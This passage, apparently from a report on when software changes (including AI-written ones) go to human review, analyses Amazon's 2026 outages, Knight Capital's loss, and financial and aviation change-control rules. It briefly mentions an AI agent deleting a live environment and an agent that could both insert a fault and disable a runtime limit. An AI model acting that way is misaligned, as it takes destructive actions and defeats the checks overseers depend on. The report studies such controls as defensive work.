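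In its own published account, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI were false, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial assertions.

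Part of this dispute is about definitions. The paper had seen a briefing that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. If an engineer asks an AI tool what to do and then does it by hand, that is an AI-assisted change but not AI-written code, so the briefing and Amazon's denial could both be accurate about the same incident. But if only one recent incident involved AI at all, they can't both be right about a pattern unless the others were older. Roytburg notes that the document no longer mentioned AI by the time of the meeting. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

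### The 90-day reset

The measure that Business Insider found in the internal documents is compatible with Amazon's denial, because it depends on the system and not on the use of AI. Treadwell called it a way of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. For 90 days it applied to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those whose failure can directly affect customers. NDTV and The Indian Express describe four requirements:

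- two people review a change before it goes ahead;
- the engineer records it in an internal documentation and approval tool;
- an automated system holds the code to Amazon's central reliability rules;
- the systems' owners, along with directors and vice presidents, audit all changes to production code in their organisations.

The outages were an event trigger that temporarily switched on a category trigger, defined by the list of systems. Amazon's reset added review where a fault would be expensive, however likely it was, whereas Meta's RADAR removes review where a fault is unlikely.

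The rule as reported sets the number of reviewers but not their rank, which makes it easier to meet than a requirement for senior sign-off, and possibly weaker. A second reviewer also adds much less if both reviewers share a blind spot. On 2 March, two colleagues who checked the engineer's plan against the same outdated wiki would both have approved it.

### Which trigger would have caught what

The Financial Times report describes two combined triggers for extra review, the use of AI and a junior or mid-level author, while the reset uses a third, the importance of the system. The incidents allow a rough test of each trigger. In the table, the one incident Amazon attributes to bad AI advice is assumed to be the 2 March outage, which the documents link to Q.

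| Trigger | Cost Explorer, December | Delivery times, 2 March | Lost orders, 5 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was used | Yes, if the rule covers an agent's actions as well as its code | Only if the engineer disclosed the advice | No |
| Author is junior or mid-level | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| System is critical | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if nobody could bypass the rule |

The AI trigger works best for the December incident. A second engineer asked to approve deleting a live environment would probably have objected, or at least asked what would happen to the customers using it. The critical-system trigger works worst there, because a tool for viewing bills would probably not be on any list of critical systems. Amazon's production-access rule covers this case because it depends on what someone is about to do. A rule that escalates every deletion in production would be narrower and take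 less reviewer time, and it would catch mistakes by both AI agents and tired engineers.

The 5 March outage is the hardest to address with a rule about AI. If Amazon's count is right, AI was not involved, yet the outage accounts for 98% of the orders lost in the two March outages. More reviewers would not have helped either, because the change reportedly never went through the approval process. The compulsory tool is the part of the reset that addresses this failure, provided that the deployment system blocks any change not recorded in it. If engineers can still bypass the tool, audits will find the violation only after the change is deployed.

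Both the AI trigger and the critical-system trigger could have sent the engineer's action on 2 March to a colleague for review, but the colleague would have caught the error only if they knew that the wiki was out of date. The action also had to count as a change. Amazon calls it an "engineering team user error", which could mean a command typed into a live system, which code review would not cover.

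Nobody can assess the seniority trigger, because the accounts don't give any of the engineers' ranks. Amazon may have based the reported rule on facts it kept internal, but no public evidence supports the rule.

### How reliably each trigger can be detected

A coding agent can label the changes it writes, and a company that controls the tool can make the label automatic. Advice is much harder to trace. When an engineer reads an AI tool's answer and types the command, nothing in the change shows where the idea came from, so the rule relies on engineers to disclose that they used AI. Some engineers will not disclose it if they then have to wait for a senior colleague.

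The AI trigger also becomes less useful for choosing which changes need extra review as AI use spreads. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* cites an internal document showing that about 60% of Amazon's retail engineering teams had adopted AI practices by February 2026 and that the company expected to reach 80%. Amazon also expected most teams to triple their software release speed. Amazon told engineers in an October memo, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, that AI would be at the centre of software engineering whatever the best practices turned out to be. A rule for AI-assisted changes would then cover nearly all changes. It could still be useful if it covered only agents that act without a person watching, since the December incident involved such an agent and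 the tool's logs would identify these cases.

Rank is a poor measure of how well an engineer knows a system. A junior engineer with two years on the checkout team may know that a wiki page is out of date when a senior engineer who joined last month does not. Agents make this problem worse because they let senior engineers change code in areas they have never worked in, and the rule would let those changes through. The number of changes the author has already made to the system would probably be a better measure, and it is as easy to look up as rank.

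A script can check whether a system is critical once someone has listed the critical systems. That list is hard to draw up because an unlisted service can bring down a listed one that depends on it, and the dependencies change every week. The list of risky code that Meta's experts drew up did much worse than a statistical model, but Amazon's task is easier. Its list has to identify the systems where a fault would be costly, and people who run an online shop know that checkout is one of them.

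### What each costs in senior engineers' time

The table uses an invented retail division that makes 10,000 changes a week. Junior and mid-level engineers write 70% of them, AI helps with 60%, and 10% touch a critical system. These shares are independent, an extra review takes an hour, and an engineer works 40 hours a week. Every change already gets one ordinary review, so the table counts only additional reviews.

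| Changes that get one extra review | Extra reviews a week | Full-time engineers needed | Engineers needed if AI helps with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 6,000 | 150 | 225 |
| By a junior or mid-level author | 7,000 | 175 | 175 |
| AI-assisted and by a junior or mid-level author | 4,200 | 105 | 158 |
| To a critical system | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |

In the first three rows, every reviewer is senior if the company wants senior sign-off. In the last row, reviewers can be of any rank, as in the reset. The real shares at Amazon could be quite different, and critical systems may well get more than a tenth of the changes. But of the four triggers, only the critical-system one has a scope the company can set directly, by shortening the list of systems. If AI triples the number of changes, the figures in every row triple too.

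Senior engineers may already have been short of time. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, by Roytburg's count. Engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left them handling more urgent incidents each day, according to Techzine, although Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more disruptions. Reviewing other people's changes also leaves senior engineers less time to update the wiki.

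The cost rule from the first section can be used to estimate when a second reviewer is worth the money. At Meta, 0.17% of changes caused an incident, and most of those had presumably been through an ordinary review. If Tier-1 changes at Amazon are similar, and a second reviewer costs $150 and catches half of what the first one missed, the extra review saves money when the average incident costs more than about $180,000, or 18,000 lost orders at an assumed profit of $10 each. Amazon lost nearly seven times as many orders in the 2 March outage and 350 times as many in the 5 March outage, although some of those shoppers surely came back later. Typical incidents are much smaller than the ones that make the news, so the case for a second reviewer is good for checkout and payments but less clear for the less critical systems on the list.

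That calculation leaves out the time two reviewers add to repairs. A site that is losing thousands of orders a minute can't wait for both of them to approve a fix. A rule like this needs an emergency route that allows review afterwards, and someone has to track how often engineers use it, since giving a reason was often enough to get past Meta's code freezes.

### Judging the reset

The 90 days, counted from the 10 March meeting, ended in early June. Treadwell had described the extra steps as temporary and promised longer-lasting safeguards, some "deterministic" (fixed rules enforced by a computer) and some "agentic" (checks by AI agents). A fixed rule that blocks any deployment without a recorded approval would permanently address the 5 March failure and take almost no reviewer time. Once that rule is in place, the case for keeping two reviewers depends on how many faults the second one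 finds.

A spring without major outages would not have proved that the reset worked. If an outage as bad as that of 5 March normally happens once a year, Amazon has a 78% chance of getting through any given 90 days without one, even if its review rules make no difference. Companies also tend to tighten their rules just after an unusually bad run, so some improvement is likely anyway. The complaints about Amazon's site and app on 27 November are not evidence that the reset failed, either. International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday* described a sharp rise in user reports that morning, but Amazon had not given a cause.

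Smaller incidents are common enough to be more informative. Amazon could compare the incident rate per change in Tier-1 systems with the rate in systems just below the cut-off, before, during and after the 90 days. It could also count the faults the second reviewer found after the first had approved the change. The number of completed reviews would be much less useful, since a second reviewer who approves everything would still raise it. The October memo calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, mainly because they are disconnected from the outcomes that matter.

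## Banks and trading firms: the Knight Capital loss and the rules on software changes

Amazon wrote its own review rules and could drop them after 90 days. Banks and trading firms have less freedom, because financial law sets some of their escalation rules. Regulators wrote most of these rules before coding agents existed, but they generally apply whether a person or an AI wrote the change. The failure of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is the best-documented example of what these rules are supposed to prevent. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update, which did not involve AI, caused about 45 minutes of unintended trading.

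### An update that missed one server

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to a program called SMARS in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. SMARS took customers' orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent them to exchanges in smaller pieces. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares already traded so that Power Peg would stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

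In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they copied the new code to SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server, and on that server the flag still started Power Peg.

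When the programme opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending pieces of them to the market, no matter how many shares it had already traded. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

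Releasing code in stages usually helps because a fault shows up while few users are exposed to it. Here it probably revealed nothing, since orders carrying the flag presumably didn't arrive until the programme opened. The quiet days between 27 July and 1 August were therefore not evidence that the update was safe. For the same reason, a count of failure-free changes should exclude any change that nobody has used yet.

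### The missing check and the unread warnings

Knight had no written procedure for deploying code to SMARS and did not require a second technician to check deployments. The SEC concluded that a double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. By the cost rule, a $150 check that catches half of such mistakes pays whenever the chance of a $460 million loss is above about 1 in 1.5 million. A script that compared the code on all eight servers would have cost less than a second technician and probably been more reliable.

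Ordinary code review might not have helped, because the new code worked and the mistake was in deploying it. A reviewer could, however, have objected to reusing the flag or asked why Power Peg was still there after nine years. A company that sends code changes to a person but treats deployment as routine is open to the same kind of mistake, and the risk is greater if a coding agent can deploy what it writes.

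Knight also failed to escalate warnings it received before it lost any money. From about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed orders for trading before the 9:30 market open, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody had the job of acting on them.

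A second warning came at the market open, when senior staff saw large positions building up in a holding account known as the 33 Account. The tool they were using to monitor it sent no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limits, so staff had to know each limit to see that Knight had passed it. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

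Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. If someone with clear authority to disconnect SMARS had done so after five minutes, the loss might have been around $50 million. That authority would have limited the damage from almost any fault in SMARS, whereas checking the eight servers would have prevented only this one.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised the response as too narrow because it would prevent only an exact repeat of the problem.

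### Limits that act while the software runs

Knight violated the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange. Their systems must block any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that exceed set limits on price or size, whether individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Each firm sets its own limits, which must be appropriate to its business.

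Unlike a review threshold, these thresholds act on what the software does once it is running, regardless of who wrote the code or how risky the change looked. A limit on duplicates can stop a program that is no longer counting its trades correctly, even if every reviewer thought it was fine.

Knight had some limits, but they did not stop the orders. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $150 million a minute, so a connected limit would have tripped in about a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of those positions. At that rate, stopping at $2 million would have cost it about $140,000. Knight also had a control on order prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

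A working limit also changes how much review a change needs. Suppose a firm-wide limit had stopped SMARS at $100 million of unwanted positions, for a loss of about $7 million:

| | No working limit | Limit at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the fault | $460 million | $7 million |
| Chance of failure above which a $150 review pays | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 23,000 |
| Failure-free changes needed to show that the risk is lower | 4.6 million | 70,000 |

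At 1,000 changes a day, a firm would need more than 12 years to collect the evidence in the first column and 70 days for the second. So a runtime limit can let a firm collect enough evidence to set a measured threshold for some high-stakes code, which testing alone could not do. This holds only if the limit works and the change doesn't touch it. An agent with access to both the trading code and the limit could introduce a fault and disable the limit in the same change. Changes to the limit, its settings or its connection to the order system should therefore always go to a person, even at a firm that lets agents change the trading code freely.

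The rule has its own escalation path, in which a firm must review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied, because of a drafting error he did not notice. Eight senior employees had given him similar signed statements, and all of them believed that the firm complied. But the reviews behind the signatures had never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so the eight extra signatures gave Knight little more protection than his alone would have.

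Knight settled for $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had cost the firm. For a firm of that size, the trading loss is surely a stronger reason than the penalty to have limits that work.

FINRA also requires people who design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it. An AI agent can't register, so a firm whose agent rewrites a trading strategy presumably needs a registered person on the escalation path to answer for the result.

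### What EU law requires of each change

The EU regulates software changes directly through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers and trading venues. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed duties.

Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, with no exemption for small or low-risk ones. For each change, a firm needs to:

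- check that it meets the firm's security requirements;
- record its purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome;
- test it in a controlled way;
- have a fall-back procedure, with somebody responsible for aborting the change or recovering from it;
- keep the function that approves changes independent of those that request and implement them.

In an emergency, a firm can make a change faster under procedures with adequate safeguards, but it must document the change, reassess it and approve it afterwards. Smaller firms can use simpler methods. But a bank can't use a score like Meta's to exempt a change from this process, though it could probably use one to decide how closely to examine the change.

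The independence requirement has the most direct effect on AI-written code. An engineer who gives an agent a task and then approves the result has both requested and approved the change. This is common in public projects, but a bank that allowed it would have trouble showing that its approvals were independent.

Article 17 is less clear on whether the approver has to be human. It refers to independent "functions", and its wording does not rule out an automated one. A bank could argue that an AI reviewer run by a separate team, under separate permissions, is independent of the agent that wrote the code. That arrangement would deal with conflicts of interest, the Commission's stated reason for separating the functions. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may well miss the same faults both times. Until a supervisor rules on the question, a human approver is the safer choice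 for anything important.

Article 16 requires source code reviews that include static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. Automated tools can do both, so a "review" need not involve a person reading the code. The amount of testing has to match the importance of the business process, which makes this requirement a category trigger. The article also applies, in proportion to the risk, to systems that staff outside the IT department build for themselves. This provision matters more now that a trader with no programming experience can have an agent build a working tool in an afternoon.

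Article 23 would make Knight's unread emails harder to excuse. Firms must assign clear roles for responding to incidents and have tools that generate alerts about unusual activity, at least for systems behind critical functions. They must prioritise those alerts so that staff can deal with incidents within the expected time, during and outside working hours. But the firm still decides what counts as unusual, and Knight might not have included an error message about a function it had stopped using nine years earlier.

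### When an incident must go to the supervisor

Under DORA, a firm must also escalate outside the company by reporting any "major" incident to its supervisor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines a major incident as one that affects a critical service and either involves malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to data losses or meets at least two of the criteria below.

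| Criterion | Threshold (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; any client the firm has identified as especially relevant |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely breach of regulatory requirements; a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
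| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical function |
| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data | Any effect on data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Smaller incidents also count together if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and would meet the test as a group. Most firms must check for such patterns every month. This should help catch an agent that keeps making the same minor mistake, provided that somebody records the agent as the cause instead of treating the incidents as unrelated bugs.

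A loss like Knight's would pass the cost threshold in about the first second of trading and the reputation threshold as soon as the press noticed it. It would never meet the duration threshold. Because these thresholds exist to inform the supervisor, they would not stop the losses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets time limits for an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. A firm still needs its own, much lower thresholds for deciding when to switch a system off.

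### Code behind the accounts

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 affects the software that listed companies use to produce their accounts. Section 404 requires a listed company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also examine those controls. The Act does not list the software it covers or mention code review. Companies and their auditors identify the figures in the accounts that could be materially wrong, then trace them to the systems that produce them.

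The general ledger is always in scope, as is code that calculates revenue, interest or loan losses or passes those amounts between systems. A marketing page is usually out of scope. Shared tools such as the deployment pipeline can come into scope when an in-scope system depends on them. Much of a bank's code is in scope, since nearly every product it sells ends up as a balance or an interest payment.

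Auditors test whether the company controls changes to this code. They typically ask for a complete list of the changes made during the year, pick a sample and look for the following evidence:

- a request for the change;
- test results;
- an approval, dated before the release, from somebody with the authority to give it who did not write the change;
- a record showing that the approved version is the one that went live.

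They also check that developers can't put their own code into production. Missing records can be a problem even if the code was right. The draft *SDLC Common Controls Catalog* (2025) from FINOS, a foundation through which banks share software, lists a possible breach of Sarbanes-Oxley among the consequences of being unable to show that changes were controlled.

This probably explains some of the caution around such code, including Meta's decision to exclude it from RADAR. A company that replaced human approval with a risk score would have to convince its auditor that the score was a reliable control, which is much harder than defending a dated approval from a colleague.

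An audit that finds an approval for each sampled change is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that people approved the changes but not that they would have noticed a fault. In terms of the cost rule, it shows that the company incurred c but reveals almost nothing about d. The sample also leaves room for missing approvals. If all 25 changes in a sample have approvals, up to 11% of the year's changes could still lack one at 95% confidence, which is 1,100 changes for a team that makes 10,000 a year.

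### Whether model risk rules reach coding tools

For 15 years, US bank supervisors' main guidance on mathematical models was a letter known as SR 11-7. It covered the danger of a bank relying on a faulty model to set prices, make loans or measure risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance does not cover AI coding tools. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Most coding tools would probably fall outside the guidance even without the footnote, because the guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and coding agents produce code.

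The guidance's definition of a model doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it doesn't cover a function that routes payments, but it does cover a program that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. If an agent writes that program, the bank should validate it as it would any other model, generally before first use. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. Many code review rules, including the two-reviewer requirement that Amazon reportedly adopted, don't require reviewers to have that standing.

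A bank that copied Meta's system could end up formally validating only the simpler, better-understood component. The regression that Meta first used to score changes looks like a model under the guidance, because it uses statistics to estimate a probability and the bank would act on the result. The AI reviewer that reads the code is generative, so it would fall outside the guidance, and the bank would have to decide for itself how to check it.

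The guidance is less strict than the EU's rules. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect banks to decide the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover through their own risk management. The OCC, which supervises national banks and is one of the agencies that issued the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

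International bodies have also stayed general. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, put 12 "sound practices" for AI out for consultation. They cover governance across the organisation and the stages of developing and deploying AI. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, notes that the report creates no new international standards, though it expects supervisors to draw on it. For now, a bank will find more about when AI-written code must go to a person in older rules on accounts and software changes than in the new guidance on AI.

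### The banks' own list of controls

With little guidance on the details, each bank has invented its own controls. In June 2025 Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Kosli, a company that sells software for managing such controls, formed a working group through FINOS to write a shared set of controls. Mike Long, Kosli's chief executive, said in the announcement that existing controls were vague, hard to justify to developers or auditors, and open to different interpretations by different teams. Kosli stands to gain from a common standard, and it discloses that it co-chairs the group with the two banks and that Deutsche Bank is both a customer and an investor (Kosli, 2026).

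The draft catalog's nearest equivalent to an escalation threshold is a deployment gate, an automatic check that blocks a release that doesn't meet set conditions. A bank might block any release with a serious new security finding or a password left in the code. It can set stricter conditions for more important systems, which the catalog suggests sorting into four tiers. Some thresholds depend on time. If a bank allows seven days to fix a serious flaw, the flaw may not block a release on the first day but will on the eighth.

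To override a gate, an engineer needs approval from an appropriate authority, a written justification and a time limit, and the bank must log all of it. In an emergency, the approver could be a security lead or the manager on call, and the system would automatically open a follow-up task for whatever the release skipped. This is stricter than Meta's rules for exceptions during code freezes.

The catalog also requires banks to identify each piece of software by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the software's contents that changes if any character changes. If Knight had compared hashes across its servers, it would have found that the eighth was different. The gate has to compare what is running with what somebody approved for that release. Checking only that each server ran software of known origin would not have been enough, because the origin of Power Peg was known.

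The draft's most obvious omission is peer review. It has controls for scanning code, tracking its origin and blocking releases, but none that specifies who must read a change or how independent they must be. FINOS's *SDLC Controls Framework Working Group* lists peer review among the core subjects to add within its first year. In June 2026, FINOS held a workshop in London on moving the controls from draft to published form (FINOS, 2026). The people writing the controls probably find peer review harder to agree on than scanning, because scanning tools already exist, while banks disagree about how much human attention a change needs.

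FINOS is more specific about AI in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board. It argues that deployed systems often drift from the design a bank approved, and that coding agents increase this risk. It proposes writing the approved design in a machine-readable form and checking code against it. Teams that build to an approved pattern can get permission to deploy much faster. This resembles Meta's treatment of runbooks, where engineers vet a repeated job once and the individual changes then get less attention. Checking code against the design would catch an agent that connected two systems that should be separate, but not one that made an arithmetic mistake inside a permitted system.

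In the same reply, FINOS asks for human approval checkpoints for agents and for records of what the agents decided and did. It wants these records instead of logs of an agent's stated reasoning, which may not match how the model reached its answer. An approver who reads only the agent's explanation of a change could approve a change that differs from the one described.

How much this matters depends partly on how good the code is. According to a report on open source in finance from the Linux Foundation (2026), FINOS's parent organisation, two thirds to three quarters of AI-generated bug fixes are fit for production. If the rest would cause a loss when released, a $150 review that catches half of them would pay for itself on any system where a bad fix costs more than about $1,200, which is true of all but a few systems at a bank.

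### One payment change under all the rules

In an invented example, a large EU bank whose shares also trade in New York asks a coding agent to make its payment service more reliable. The agent adds 14 lines of code that resend any payment that gets no reply within ten seconds. Every test passes, but the code does not check whether the first attempt went through, so if only the reply was lost, the bank pays twice. This is a smaller version of Power Peg's fault, since neither program checks what it has already done.

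DORA applies first. Someone independent of the engineer who gave the agent its task should approve the change. Because payments are a critical function, the bank also has to test the change more heavily than it would test a change to an internal report. The useful test is one in which a payment succeeds but the reply is lost. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have overlooked this case in both.

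Payments alter the cash balances in the bank's accounts, so the change almost certainly falls under Sarbanes-Oxley too. The same independent approval can satisfy both laws if the bank records it before the release and can show that the approved version went live. The model risk guidance does not apply, because the agent is generative AI and the resending code is a plain rule. If the agent had also adjusted the statistical model that scores payments for fraud, that part would need validation. A FINOS-style gate would check for security flaws, exposed passwords and outdated components, and would pass the change because it has none of these.

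So the outcome depends on whether one person notices a missing check in 14 lines. Suppose that person misses it. The bank makes a million payments a day, averaging €200, and in 0.5% of them the reply gets lost after the money has gone. It would then send 5,000 duplicate payments a day, worth €1 million in total.

This incident is small by DORA's main measures of size. It affects at most 5,000 paying customers a day out of 2 million, or 0.25%, and 0.5% of transactions, both far below the 10% thresholds, and the service never goes down. However, the bank has to refund its customers, and those refunds count in full even if it later recovers the money from the recipients. The cost passes €100,000 after about two and a half hours, which meets one criterion for a major incident. Repeated complaints from different customers meet a second, the reputation criterion. The incident is then major, and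 the bank must report it to its supervisor.

None of these rules would have required a limit that stopped the duplicates automatically. The Market Access Rule requires one for stock exchange orders, but it does not cover payments. The bank could still borrow the idea by counting payments with the same payer, recipient and amount, and switching off resending when more than 20 appear within ten minutes. The fault produces about 35 in that time, so the limit would trip after about six minutes, at a cost of about €4,000. The limit would have to be higher than the usual number of genuine repeat payments in ten minutes, or the bank would keep switching off a feature that works. The alert should go to an on-call engineer authorized to undo the change without waiting for its original approver, who may be asleep.

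## Aircraft software: when a tool's output may go unchecked

In the bank's payment service, a fault in 14 lines went live because one reviewer overlooked it. Aircraft software has to pass many separate checks before it flies, and how many depends on how much harm a failure could do. The main standard for those checks, DO-178C, dates from 2011, long before language models could write useful code. It has no special rule for AI-written code, but it does have a rule for when a company may use a tool's output without checking it.

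RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, produced DO-178C with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts it as one way of showing that software meets the regulations. A company may propose another method. But if it chooses DO-178C, it should meet every objective for its software's level, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

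### Five levels

A level, short for integrity level, is a grade based on the harm a failure could cause. Engineers assign it through a safety assessment of the whole system. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the flight control computer as a typical example of Level A.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Test coverage required |
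|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that struggles to fly | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much busier crew | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 | None |
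| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is a result the company must show evidence of, for example that the source code follows the project's coding standard. Independence means that the person who verifies an item did not write it, and that the company has documented the separation.

For the most dangerous software, the standard mostly adds a requirement for independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. Moving from Level C to Level A adds only nine objectives, but 25 more need independence. The move from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives, with only three more needing independence.

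The author of AI-written code may be unclear. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* recommends treating AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a person, and holds designers responsible for the result. The roadmap is mainly about AI on board aircraft, but the same principle would make the engineer who prompted a model the author of its code. That engineer could not then be the independent verifier, so the self-review that Agarwal and colleagues found to be common in public projects would not satisfy an objective that requires independence.

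Level D is much more permissive. The team tests the software against its high-level requirements, and the source code is not part of the data that define the certified product. Level D code written by a language model could probably fly without anyone having read it. Level E has no objectives, though the company still has to justify the classification to the regulator.

The levels also apply when a company modifies approved software. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out the steps. The company analyses which parts of the software the change could affect, repeats any verification the analysis shows is needed, and summarises the results in its certification documents. If a small edit needs little new testing, the company has to show why.

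### Three kinds of test coverage

Test coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the code. Thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing, make a good example. In this simplified version, they may open only on the ground, and only if the pilot pulls a lever or a mechanic runs a test:

```
open = false;
if (on_ground && (lever_pulled || ground_test)) {
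    open = true;
}
```

The symbol `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or".

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Here, a single test with the aircraft on the ground and the lever pulled meets that requirement, but it doesn't check that the reversers stay shut when they should.

Decision coverage also requires every decision to be true at least once and false at least once. A second test achieves that, with the aircraft in the air, the lever untouched and no ground test running.

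Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests do this:

| Test | On ground | Lever pulled | Ground test | Reversers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

Only the aircraft's position changes between tests 1 and 2, only the lever between tests 1 and 3, and only the ground test between tests 3 and 4. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

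Suppose a language model wrote `||` in place of `&&`. The two tests for decision coverage would still pass, although the reversers would now open in flight if the pilot pulled the lever. MC/DC would expose the fault because, to show that the lever affects the result in the faulty code, a tester has to pull it in flight with no ground test running. The reversers would then open when they are required to stay shut.

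MC/DC can still miss a condition that was left out of the code. If the model had omitted `on_ground`, testers could reach full coverage of the remaining two conditions without simulating flight. The duplicate payments also resulted from a missing check. DO-178C reduces this risk by requiring teams to derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests cover. A requirement that the reversers open only on the ground should lead to a test in simulated flight, even if the code omits that condition.

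Teams must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. This tracing is useful with language models, which sometimes add features nobody requested. Such a feature has no requirement to trace to, so someone has to justify it or remove it.

### When a tool needs qualification

A team can meet an objective with a tool instead of by hand, but if nobody verifies the tool's output, the team must first qualify the tool, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Qualifying a tool means producing formal evidence that it is dependable enough for that use. The companion standard DO-330 describes how to do this.

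A team can use a tool unqualified unless it replaces, reduces or automates a required check without anyone verifying the result. This applies to language models as much as to text editors, since O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* defines a software tool to include any program that helps to develop, test or analyse software.

If the tool does need qualification, DO-178C sorts it by the harm that its mistakes could do. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists three criteria:

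- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error. A program that generates flight code is an example.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a check and could miss an error, when the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other work. An example is a tool that proves the code never divides by zero, if the team then drops some of its tests.
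- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but replaces only the check it performs. A program that checks code against a coding standard is an example.

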